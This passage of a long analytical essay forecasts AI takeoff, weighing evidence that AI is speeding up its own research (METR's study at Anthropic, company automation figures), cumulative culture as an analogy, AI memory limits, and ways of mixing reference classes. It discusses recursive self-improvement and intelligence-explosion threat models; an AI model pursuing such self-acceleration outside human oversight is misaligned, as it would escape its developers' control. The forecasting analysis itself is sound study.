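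Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is about one. Efficiency in pretraining has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of researchers and experimental chips. But the paper also cites estimates that efficiency across the whole process of making a model grows between 3.5-fold and ten-fold a year. If ten-fold is right and effort only triples, *r* is about 2.1.

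### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much the effort does rise. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and find that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They call an acceleration self-sustaining when progress would keep speeding up even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. With *r* at one, this requires those 4.5 points to double the research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

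The estimate of how much each point actually adds to productivity comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the comparison, scores 16 points more than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was close to nothing. A four-fold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by nearly half, but it would have to double research effort too. The loop is therefore a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be, which corresponds to a multiplication factor below one in Fermi's reactor.

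This result depends heavily on weak numbers. If *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% would already make the loop self-sustaining. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' four-fold figure is very likely too high. If AI only doubled their productivity, each point would be worth about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones did. In a note on the work, METR (2026), where the lead author is based, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

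Cunningham and colleagues also correct Good, arguing that even an AI that could do every part of AI research as well as people wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Fully automated research would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or chips ran short.

### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a fair reason for this, which is that public tests can show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the work inside a laboratory. The figures vary a great deal according to what they count:

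| What the figure counts | Change | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, as a share of what Anthropic added to its products and systems | Over 80% by May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Engineers' own estimate of their gain in productivity | About 4-fold | Anthropic's staff |
| Research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
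| Speed of improvement in models' test scores | About 1.9-fold since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The change is smaller in measures that are closer to progress itself. The amount of code increased eightfold, while the rate of improvement roughly doubled.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic arrived at 26%. Anthropic rated its research work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large portions of it under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages.

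A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, even if the raters were generous, but it measures the share of the work, not the speed of research. Suppose that 26% of working time went on these tasks and that Claude did them instantly and without supervision. Research would then go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the other 74% would take as long as before. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes it at Anthropic, where human code review had become the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code. Google seems to have a similar problem. AI writes more than 75% of its production code, according to Huxiu, but only 11.9% of its code changes go through with very little human involvement.

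In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This too is the company's own measurement. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably find the tools worth using, but the spending doesn't show what they got for it.

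Companies have also begun to use AI to improve hardware. Huxiu reports OpenAI's claim that AI improved a chip design by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. That would be a useful gain for one design, but modest compared with the doublings chipmakers used to get every two years.

### What outsiders have found

METR tested a small version of the problem using a volunteer contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve an already highly tuned version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy gains, but so will any laboratory that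 has been working on a problem for years.

The best independent evidence is METR's eleven-week study inside Anthropic in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up in model improvement, and is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. METR found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the year ahead, but judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

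In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that METR allows for a true speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as other explanations, and thought any of them might have started the acceleration but not kept it going for a year.

This is compatible with what Anthropic said in August, though the two seem to conflict. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company has promised stronger security and monitoring at the two-fold level. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. That is uncomfortably close to the two-fold level, and METR's uncertainty extends well past it.

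There are good reasons to be careful with this evidence. The passages that Anthropic cut from METR's report include most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, and that it came out just before the company planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may like a story about AI that builds itself. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, saying that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The four-fold figure that Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on also comes from a staff survey. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated research, and that almost all of it depends on what companies choose to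 release.

Commentators disagree about how far AI is improving its own development. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement. On the other side, the blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI classified Astra 6.2, a November model, as having "High" self-improvement ability, and that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up its training and releases. OpenAI's rating is a judgement about its own model's ability, so it doesn't show how much faster research is going. The British government's AI Security Institute took a middle position at the end of November. According to its *Technical primer*, AI agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects propose ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

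### One acceleration or many

METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't yet show a self-sustaining loop. Rodriguez describes the plot of Anthropic's test scores as a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A laboratory that adopted a very good tool once would produce the same kind of graph, with a single bend followed by a steeper trend. Typists presumably saw a similar bend when they got word processors. A loop with *r* above one would produce a line that keeps getting steeper, because each better model would speed up the work on the next.

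To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs data on several model generations, including the number of staff and chips used for each. If the time between equal gains keeps shrinking while staff and chips grow at their usual rate, the loop is getting stronger. If it shrinks once and then stays constant, the company has gained only a one-time speedup. The shrinking would probably appear first in skills that a computer can check, such as making training code faster. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these narrow skills could improve rapidly while the broader ones that matter to the economy lag behind, so the test has to cover both.

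People misuse the criterion mostly by not being clear about what counts. Some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI helps to improve AI at all, while others reserve it for full automation or for growth that keeps accelerating. It began years ago by the loosest definition but hasn't begun by the strictest, so a claim that it has "started" means little unless the speaker says how strong the feedback loop is.

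This criterion favours neither comparison. Human evolution had no feedback loop in which brains improved the process that produced them, and technology has had many feedback loops that were too weak or too slow to run away. If AI's loop stays weak, both comparisons remain usable, and this criterion has a likelihood ratio of about one, which leaves the 3% to 4% chance of a jump from the earlier criteria roughly unchanged. If the loop becomes self-sustaining, both comparisons will fail, because the record of past technologies comes from industries in which human researchers set the pace, and the record of evolution comes from a process that its products never helped to run.

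The 3% to 4% should therefore be applied to AI development only while people, or the chips they buy, limit the pace of research. After that, a forecaster can rely only on the arithmetic of the loop, and *r* could be anywhere from well below one to well above it. That uncertainty justifies a much wider range of forecasts for the speed of progress, including the possibility that fully automated research is rather slow.

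## Cumulative culture as a third comparison

Human brains have shrunk a little since the Ice Age, yet in that time people have gone from hunting with spears to landing on the moon. Genes can't explain most of that change. Each generation learned what earlier ones had worked out and added to it, a process called cumulative culture. If this process explains the rise of humans better than clever individual brains do, it may also be a better comparison for AI.

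The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a wheel with a catch that stops it slipping back. Someone improves a tool, others copy it accurately enough to keep the improvement, and the next improvement starts from there. People eventually have things that none of them could have invented alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They lived on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but they didn't know how to prepare it properly, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him.

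In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began to model culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that gradual cultural accumulation produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution can. They add that until recently human tools weren't obviously more complex than things made by animals without culture, such as the ventilated mounds that termites build.

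### Between evolution and engineering

Culture resembles natural selection in that variants arise, some spread more than others, and nobody plans the whole. But people usually change a tool because they want a better one, and like engineers they can copy their rivals. On the five criteria, culture looks more like engineering than evolution:

| Criterion | Cumulative culture | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
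| Target | People want useful results, though they also copy the useless habits of people they admire | Engineering |
| Competition | Many groups, with copying between them | Engineering |
| Feedback | From an afternoon's trial to a lifetime | In between |
| Intermediate versions | A slightly worse spear still works, and neighbours can see it | Engineering |
| Recursive improvement | Language and writing improved the passing on of knowledge, very slowly at first | Neither |

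The archaeological record shows uneven progress, whereas a forecaster who had only this table would have expected smooth progress from the start. Hand axes appeared about 1.8 million years ago and then changed little for more than a million years. Elaborate toolkits with needles, drills and throwing sticks became common only about 40,000 years ago. The five criteria seem to leave out how much of what one generation learns reaches the next.

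### Copying accuracy

Suppose a master teaches a skill to one apprentice, who later teaches one more, and so on. If each apprentice learns correctly with probability *p*, the skill is lost after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) attempts at teaching.

| Copied correctly | Average length of the chain | Chance of lasting 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |

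A seemingly small increase from 90% to 95% doubles the time in which someone might improve the skill. Ngo used this example in his essay on the takeoffs debate.

A threshold appears only when masters teach more than one apprentice. If each master teaches 1.1 apprentices on average and 90% of them learn correctly, each master leaves 0.99 successors and the skill slowly dies out. At 95%, each leaves 1.045, and the number of people with the skill doubles about every 16 generations. The multiplication factor in Fermi's pile follows the same arithmetic.

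Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a whole group's stock of skills. The group starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another basic skill, combines two existing skills, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these four events and treated a low loss rate as the result of accurate copying.

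When more than half of the steps were losses, the group sometimes had no culture. At exactly half, a little culture accumulated, and at 40% the number, complexity and usefulness of skills rose sharply. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of culture. The rate of combination explained 30%, while the rate of new invention had no significant effect.

This threshold is partly a result of the simulation's design. Nearly every step adds or removes one skill, so gains and losses cancel out when half of the steps are losses. When 40% are losses, the group gains an average of 0.2 skills per step, or about 1,000 over the whole run. The threshold would be about one half whatever humans or chimpanzees were like. Loss was still the most important factor when Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently, so that general result is more reliable than the exact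 threshold. They also point out that nobody has measured how accurately different species copy.

One of Ngo's readers objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. With 1.1 apprentices per master, a one-step skill survives if people copy each step correctly 91% of the time, but a five-step skill needs 98% and a twenty-step skill 99.5%. As copying improves, skills would cross their thresholds one after another, so the total number of skills might grow gradually even if each one spread suddenly. Ngo accepted that his argument wasn't conclusive, but he thought copying accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others, which is true of most technology.

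### When brains and culture grow together

Lewis and Laland left brains out, but Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated 50 groups of creatures whose brains could evolve. A bigger brain makes survival harder but holds more knowledge, which makes survival easier. The creatures can learn alone or from others, and how much they rely on others also evolves. Muthukrishna and colleagues called a culture cumulative if a typical individual, learning alone, had less than a 0.1% chance of matching the group's average knowledge.

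In most runs, the creatures went on learning mainly by themselves. In a few, a larger stock of knowledge favoured brains that were better at copying and storing it, and those brains in turn let more knowledge build up. Where learning from others was already common, this happened under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. If all the creatures started by learning alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be nearly perfect. Muthukrishna and colleagues say their assumptions may exaggerate this difficulty.

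The loop also required creatures that were good enough at learning alone to discover something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless. Their environment had to offer large rewards for knowledge. Reproduction had to be spread fairly equally among them, because very strong competition between individuals favoured those who learned alone, and many of those populations died out.

Other models help explain why the loop is rare. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that rough copying evolves when learning alone is costly and infrequent, and that it works well for simple skills and easy problems. Accurate copying needs stricter conditions, so many species may learn habits from one another without ever building on them.

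*The cultural evolution of cultural evolution* proposes a more gradual account, in which our ancestors acquired the capacity for cumulative culture through culture itself. Early humans already learned a good deal from one another. Useful skills spread because parents with those skills had more children, who learned the skills from them. Some of those skills changed whom people paid attention to and learned from. On this account, copying improved in stages, without a single genetic change that pushed it past a threshold.

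### Group size and lost skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest toolkits anyone has recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that their descendants stopped doing both.

Henrich explained this by population size in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people fall short, typically by an amount *α*, but results vary by an amount *β*, and a few learners surpass their teacher. A larger group has more chances of producing such a learner. With *N* learners, the group's average skill changes in each generation by:

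−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

A group needs about 620 learners to keep a skill if *α* is seven times *β*, and about 4,550 if *α* is nine times *β*. An isolated group of 4,000 would therefore keep a skill with the first ratio and gradually lose one with the second, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

Critics doubt that this is what happened. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised both the archaeological evidence and the assumption that everyone copies the best person. The timing is also a problem for Henrich, since the Tasmanians seem to have given up fish and bone tools thousands of years after the sea rose, perhaps because hunting had become a better use of their time.

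Laboratory experiments support the narrower claim that larger groups are better at keeping difficult skills. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Players could make arrowheads, which was easy, or a fishing net, which was harder but more rewarding, and they could learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what the experimenters had shown them at the start, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

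*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that other experiments, like the models, found accumulation more likely with teaching or language and in larger groups. Participants could also improve a device without understanding why it worked, as long as they copied successful versions. A group's connections matter as well as its size. Partly connected groups can do better than fully connected ones because, when everyone sees everything at once, people tend to settle on the same early solution and stop exploring others.

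### Culture in other animals

Several recent findings suggest that other species have small amounts of cumulative culture. Until recently, most researchers thought they had none, as we would expect if cumulative culture had a sharp threshold.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box. Other bees learned to open it from the trained bees, but bees without a demonstrator never did. This shows that bees can learn a behaviour from each other that is too hard to discover alone, though the researchers had to supply the original invention.

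Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, found a few cases of cumulative culture in wild chimpanzees and concluded that contact between groups had helped these cases arise. According to the University of Zurich, where one site had a complex set of tools and another had only its simpler parts, genetic markers showed that females had once migrated between them. Females also seem to matter within groups, since Lind and Lindenfors (2010), in *The Number of Cultural Traits Is Correlated with Female Group Size*, found that chimpanzee communities with more females had more reported traditions, while the number of males made no difference.

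Bighorn sheep are a clearer case of improvement over time, because people watched it happen. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes sheep that conservationists moved to places where the original herds had died out. At first the sheep didn't migrate, but over decades their migrations lengthened and they became better at reaching fresh grazing as it appeared higher up the mountains.

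These cases are still disputed. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers mostly infer the history of a chimpanzee technique by comparing sites, and haven't seen it develop. But if even some of the cases hold up, the ability to accumulate culture comes in degrees, and only its effects increased suddenly. Chimpanzees may have had a weak ratchet for a very long time without it making much difference to their place in the world.

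### The overhang argument for AI

Some people who expect sudden progress have used Muthukrishna and colleagues' model against Christiano's view that humans rose rapidly because evolution's target changed. In the model, selection rewards useful knowledge throughout, and culture can still take off once copying becomes accurate enough. By analogy, AI systems may already be good at learning individually and lack only the ability to build on what other systems have learned. Once they gained that ability, a large overhang of unused learning ability could turn into rapid progress, even if developers had been selecting for usefulness all along.

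Shah, who had defended Christiano's view of the target, found the model reasonably compelling and moved slightly towards expecting jumps. But he doubted that AI would need social learning for the reason humans did. A human brain needs disproportionately more resources as it grows, and it dies. Suppose a brain that can learn *n* things needs *n*² units of resources. One brain that discovers 100 things needs 10,000 units, while 100 brains that each discover one thing and use another unit of capacity to learn from the rest need 400 in total. If the cost of an AI model grows in proportion to its size, one large model costs 100 and the hundred small ones cost 200, so dividing the work saves no money.

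Sharing can save time, however, because a hundred copies could run a hundred slow experiments at once instead of one model running them one after another. Shah's argument therefore better supports the claim that AI doesn't need a society to store knowledge than the claim that sharing would be useless.

### Pope's bottleneck

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a more direct reply in 2023. He argued that humans escaped a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. In most species, nearly all of the 1.2 billion adjustments a brain makes in twenty years are lost when the animal dies. If human culture passed on even one ten-thousandth of them, that would still be about 120,000 adjustments per generation, compared with one from evolution. On this view, human brains had been improving fairly steadily, and the sudden change came when people began passing on much more of what they learned.

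AI developers waste far less learning than this. They spend their money on a few large models and keep the results, rather than training millions of small models and deleting them all to keep only a slightly better starting point. Pope thought OpenAI's preliminary experiments for GPT-4 probably used less computing power than the final training run.

That last guess may not hold for later models, since Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, but this hardly affects the argument. Even if experiments used ten times as much computing power as the final run, and researchers learned nothing from them, the waste would be ten-fold, far less than a billion-fold. Recycling old models wouldn't help much either. If each new model uses four times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier ones together used only a third as much as the new one (1/4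 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on).

Pope thought a fast takeoff could still come from AI doing AI research, or from AI systems that gather their own training data, though he expected both to be less abrupt than the human case. He also concluded that forecasters should stop using human evolution as evidence about AI takeoff. That goes too far, because AI might have a similar bottleneck somewhere other than in training.

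### What AI systems keep from their work

The comparison with cumulative culture is probably weakest after training, because using a language model normally doesn't change it. An AI agent may spend a day working out why a company's software keeps crashing, but unless someone saves what it found, the next agent has to start over. The same thing happens when an animal learns something and dies without teaching it to its young.

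A rough calculation suggests how much might be going to waste. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens, or fragments of words, every month. That is about 80 times the roughly 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, and a year's use would be about 1,000 times as much. Most of this text is routine, and companies do train later models on some of what users write, so the useful part must be far smaller. Even the full factor of 1,000 is far below Pope's billion.

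Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without losing earlier skills. It is hard because a neural network stores many things in the same numbers, so training it on something new can damage what it already knows. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes about a passage, train on them and then answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the plain passage, and 47% once it had learned to write better notes. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

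Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and save notes that it can read before the next task. A file can be copied exactly, but an AI that rewrites it may not preserve its contents. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe a system that kept a growing document of advice. By the sixtieth rewrite, the document was over 18,000 tokens long, and the system scored 66.7% on its tasks. The next rewrite shortened the document to 122 tokens and erased the gain, dropping the score to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the system had scored with no advice. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by having the system add and edit separate entries instead of rewriting everything.

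Some researchers have also let AI agents learn from one another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), by Zhaotian Weng and colleagues, compared two ways for coding agents to improve their own programs. In one, discoveries passed only down each agent's line of descendants, much as traits do in separate species. In the other, agents shared their experience across the group. The sharing group scored 71.0% on a standard set of software problems, against 56.7% for the best earlier method. Copying between lineages distinguishes culture from natural selection, and it seems to have helped considerably here. However, this is only one experiment, on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

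Contact between AI agents doesn't by itself produce a culture. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages. The agents hardly changed in response to one another, and the researchers attributed the lack of lasting influence partly to the absence of a shared memory. A large population also matters less for AI than for Henrich's Tasmanians. If copying is perfect, *α* is zero in his formula, and a single learner is enough to keep a skill.

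AI therefore probably has a smaller version of the human bottleneck, and removing it could speed up progress noticeably. A discontinuity is less likely, because partial solutions are already useful. Saved notes, shared files and regular retraining each recover some of the lost learning, and developers can improve them gradually. Early humans had no equivalent of a company that would pay for slightly better copying. The danger is that systems' ability to learn within a single task grows for years while their memory does not, and then a new method suddenly lets them keep nearly everything they learn. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of a jump seems enough to allow for this, and would raise the earlier estimate from 3–4% to 4–6%.

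Developers could measure whether the overhang is growing by giving an agent a long series of related tasks and comparing its results on the last few with those of a fresh copy of the same model. They could then give the agent's notes to the fresh copy and see how much of the gap closes. If the experienced agent does little better than a fresh copy without the notes in each new generation of models, even though the models learn more and more within a single task, unused learning is building up.

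## Whether and how to mix comparisons

Like cumulative culture, AI development falls somewhere between natural selection and engineering. Anyone who picks a single comparison has to ignore some of the evidence, so many forecasters mix them. They can do it in three ways:

- Averaging: take a forecast from each comparison and combine the numbers, giving some more weight than others.
- Dividing: use different comparisons for different parts of the process, such as evolution for the search inside training and technology for the industry around it.
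- Switching: use one comparison up to some stage, such as the point where AI does most AI research, and another after it.

### Averaging the forecasts

Suppose the evolution comparison gives a 60% chance of a jump and the technology comparison gives 5%, and a forecaster weights them 30 to 70. These numbers are invented. The straight average is:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%

The other common rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so 60% means odds of 1.5, and 5% means odds of 1/19. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as raising each one to the power of its weight and multiplying:

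1.5^0.3 × (1/19)^0.7 = 0.144

Odds of 0.144 correspond to a probability of 12.6%, a little over half of the straight average.

The two rules treat confident forecasts differently. If the technology comparison gave 0.1% instead of 5%, the probability would fall by only about five percentage points, but the odds would fall by a factor of more than fifty.

| Chance of a jump from technology | Straight average | Average of log-odds |
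|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.5% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 18.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 18.1% | 0.9% |

The straight average can't fall below 18%, because the evolution comparison contributes that much by itself. If we average log-odds instead, one very confident forecast can pull the result almost to zero, even if the other comparison disagrees strongly.

If the forecaster thinks that exactly one comparison is right, and that there's a 30% chance it's evolution, then the laws of probability require the straight average. The straight average also doesn't depend on how the forecaster describes the alternatives. Suppose "no jump" is split into fast continuous progress and slow progress, with probabilities of 35% and 5% under the evolution comparison and 25% and 70% under the technology comparison. The straight average for a jump is still 21.5%, but weighted multiplication across the three outcomes gives 15.1%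 instead of 12.6%.

An advantage of the log-odds rule is that a forecaster can adjust for new evidence before or after averaging and get the same result. Suppose a new fact is three times as probable if progress is gradual as if it jumps. The log-odds rule then puts the probability of a jump at 4.6% in either order. The straight average gives 11.2% if the forecaster adjusts each comparison's forecast before averaging, and 8.4% if they adjust the average afterwards. To get 8.4% by adjusting each forecast first, the forecaster also has to cut the weight on evolution from 30% to 21%, because the evolution comparison had made the new fact less likely than the engineering comparison had.

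The textbook way of adjusting weights like this often does worse in tests than cruder methods. It allows for doubt about which model is right but assumes that only one of them is, so as evidence accumulates it puts nearly all the weight on a single model, even if a blend would fit better. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), an essay in favour of using several reference classes, cited work on this problem.

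Averaging log-odds has worked well for combining people's forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled predictions of 69 political events from more than 1,300 people. A rule that averaged log-odds and then pushed the result further from 50% beat several common alternatives. That extra push makes sense when each forecaster knows something the others don't, which isn't true of the evolution and technology comparisons. Here the forecaster is mainly unsure which comparison applies, so a straight average of the probabilities seems the better default. It's still worth calculating both averages, because a conclusion that holds at 21.5% but fails at 12.6% depends on which one is used.

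### Dividing the process

A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* objected that averaging treats each worldview as a single black box that makes predictions about everything. Dividing the development process into parts avoids this by letting us assess each comparison separately for each part.

Suppose the evolution comparison gives a 40% chance that training will produce some important ability that nobody selected for. Suppose the technology comparison gives an 80% chance that, if so, weaker models will have shown a weaker form of the ability and companies will have developed it from there. That leaves a 20% chance that they won't have done so, and the chance of a jump is:

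40% × 20% = 8%

The forecaster multiplies 40% by 20% because a jump requires both events. Averaging the two numbers would make no sense, since they are probabilities of different events.

Dividing also lets us use each comparison where it fits. The price of a given level of performance has many precedents in technology, while evolution is a more natural guide to abilities that arise as by-products, such as the arithmetic GPT-3 learned by predicting text.

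It is hard to draw a line between the search inside training and the industry around it, because researchers decide what training rewards and which experiments to repeat at larger sizes. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that people have limited time for opening black boxes, and that the practical question is which ones to open first. Someone who can't say how training and industry interact will probably do better to average the two comparisons and say so.

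### Switching at a stage

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a jump while people still do most AI research, using the record of technology. They think there's an 80% chance that AI will take over most of the research before it's far beyond human ability. After that, no record is much help, and they guess a 20% chance of a jump. The chance of no jump at any stage is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.2) = 79.8%

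The overall chance of a jump is therefore about 20%, close to the straight average of 21.5%. But the switching forecast also shows when the danger is greatest, which the average doesn't. It puts about three-quarters of the risk after AI takes over most of the research, a change that people might recognise when it happens. A regulator could prepare stricter tests in advance and start using them then.

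This depends on recognising when the switch happens. By August 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code but leading only about a quarter of its research work, so the switch has happened if measured by code but not if measured by research leadership. The forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand, because otherwise any surprise could be taken as evidence that the switch had just happened.

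### Davidson's reference classes

Two well-known forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, from 2020 and 2021, are now out of date but still show what mixing comparisons involves in practice. Neither predicted how abruptly powerful AI would arrive.

Davidson (2021) wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to estimate how likely AGI was by 2036. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and had since heard only how much effort the field was making and that nobody had built AGI yet.

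He treated each year as an attempt with an unknown but constant chance of success. A classic formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace handles this kind of problem. After 64 years of failure it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 at 20%. But Laplace's formula assumes that the very first attempt had a 50% chance, which is absurd for AGI in 1956. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller chance, 1 in *X*. On his preferred settings, the chance by 2036 then works out as:

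16 ÷ (*X* + 79)

He used four reference classes to choose *X*:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Over 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Under 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Under 1 in 100, perhaps under 1 in 300 | Weakly |
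| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Davidson combined these by judgement because he didn't find a precise formula useful. He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300, which gives about a 4% chance by 2036. He called all the arguments behind these figures fairly weak, and thought someone could reasonably choose figures that differed by a factor of three or more.

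He then averaged again over ways of counting effort. He gave 30% weight each to calendar years, researchers' working time and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This raised the central estimate to 8%. Less generous choices gave 1%, and more generous ones gave 18%.

The report also shows how much the forecast depends on whether the weights are updated on the record so far. If a forecaster gives equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and never changes the weights, the chance of success by 2036 is 9.5%. But someone who had believed 1 in 10 should have expected success long before 2020. Adjusting for the lack of success by then cuts the weight on 1 in 10 from a third to about 7%, and lowers the chance by 2036 to 5.4%.

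Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do and expected readers to add it. That was a reasonable way to find a starting point, but it shows that a mix of reference classes can leave out important facts about the case. Because nobody had built AGI by 2025, his method lowers the central estimate from 8% to 4.6%, however much AI had improved by then.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She had no direct way of knowing, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into making it. That question has several answers, which she called anchors. These are the typical figures and weights in Epoch AI's summary, measured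 in arithmetic operations:

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Training a neural network with the brain's processing power (three versions) | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| The same, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
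| More than any of these suggest | Not given | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. She then combined the anchors with forecasts of what companies could afford, and got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 50% chance by about 2052.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The strange anchors did not cause the error, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result.

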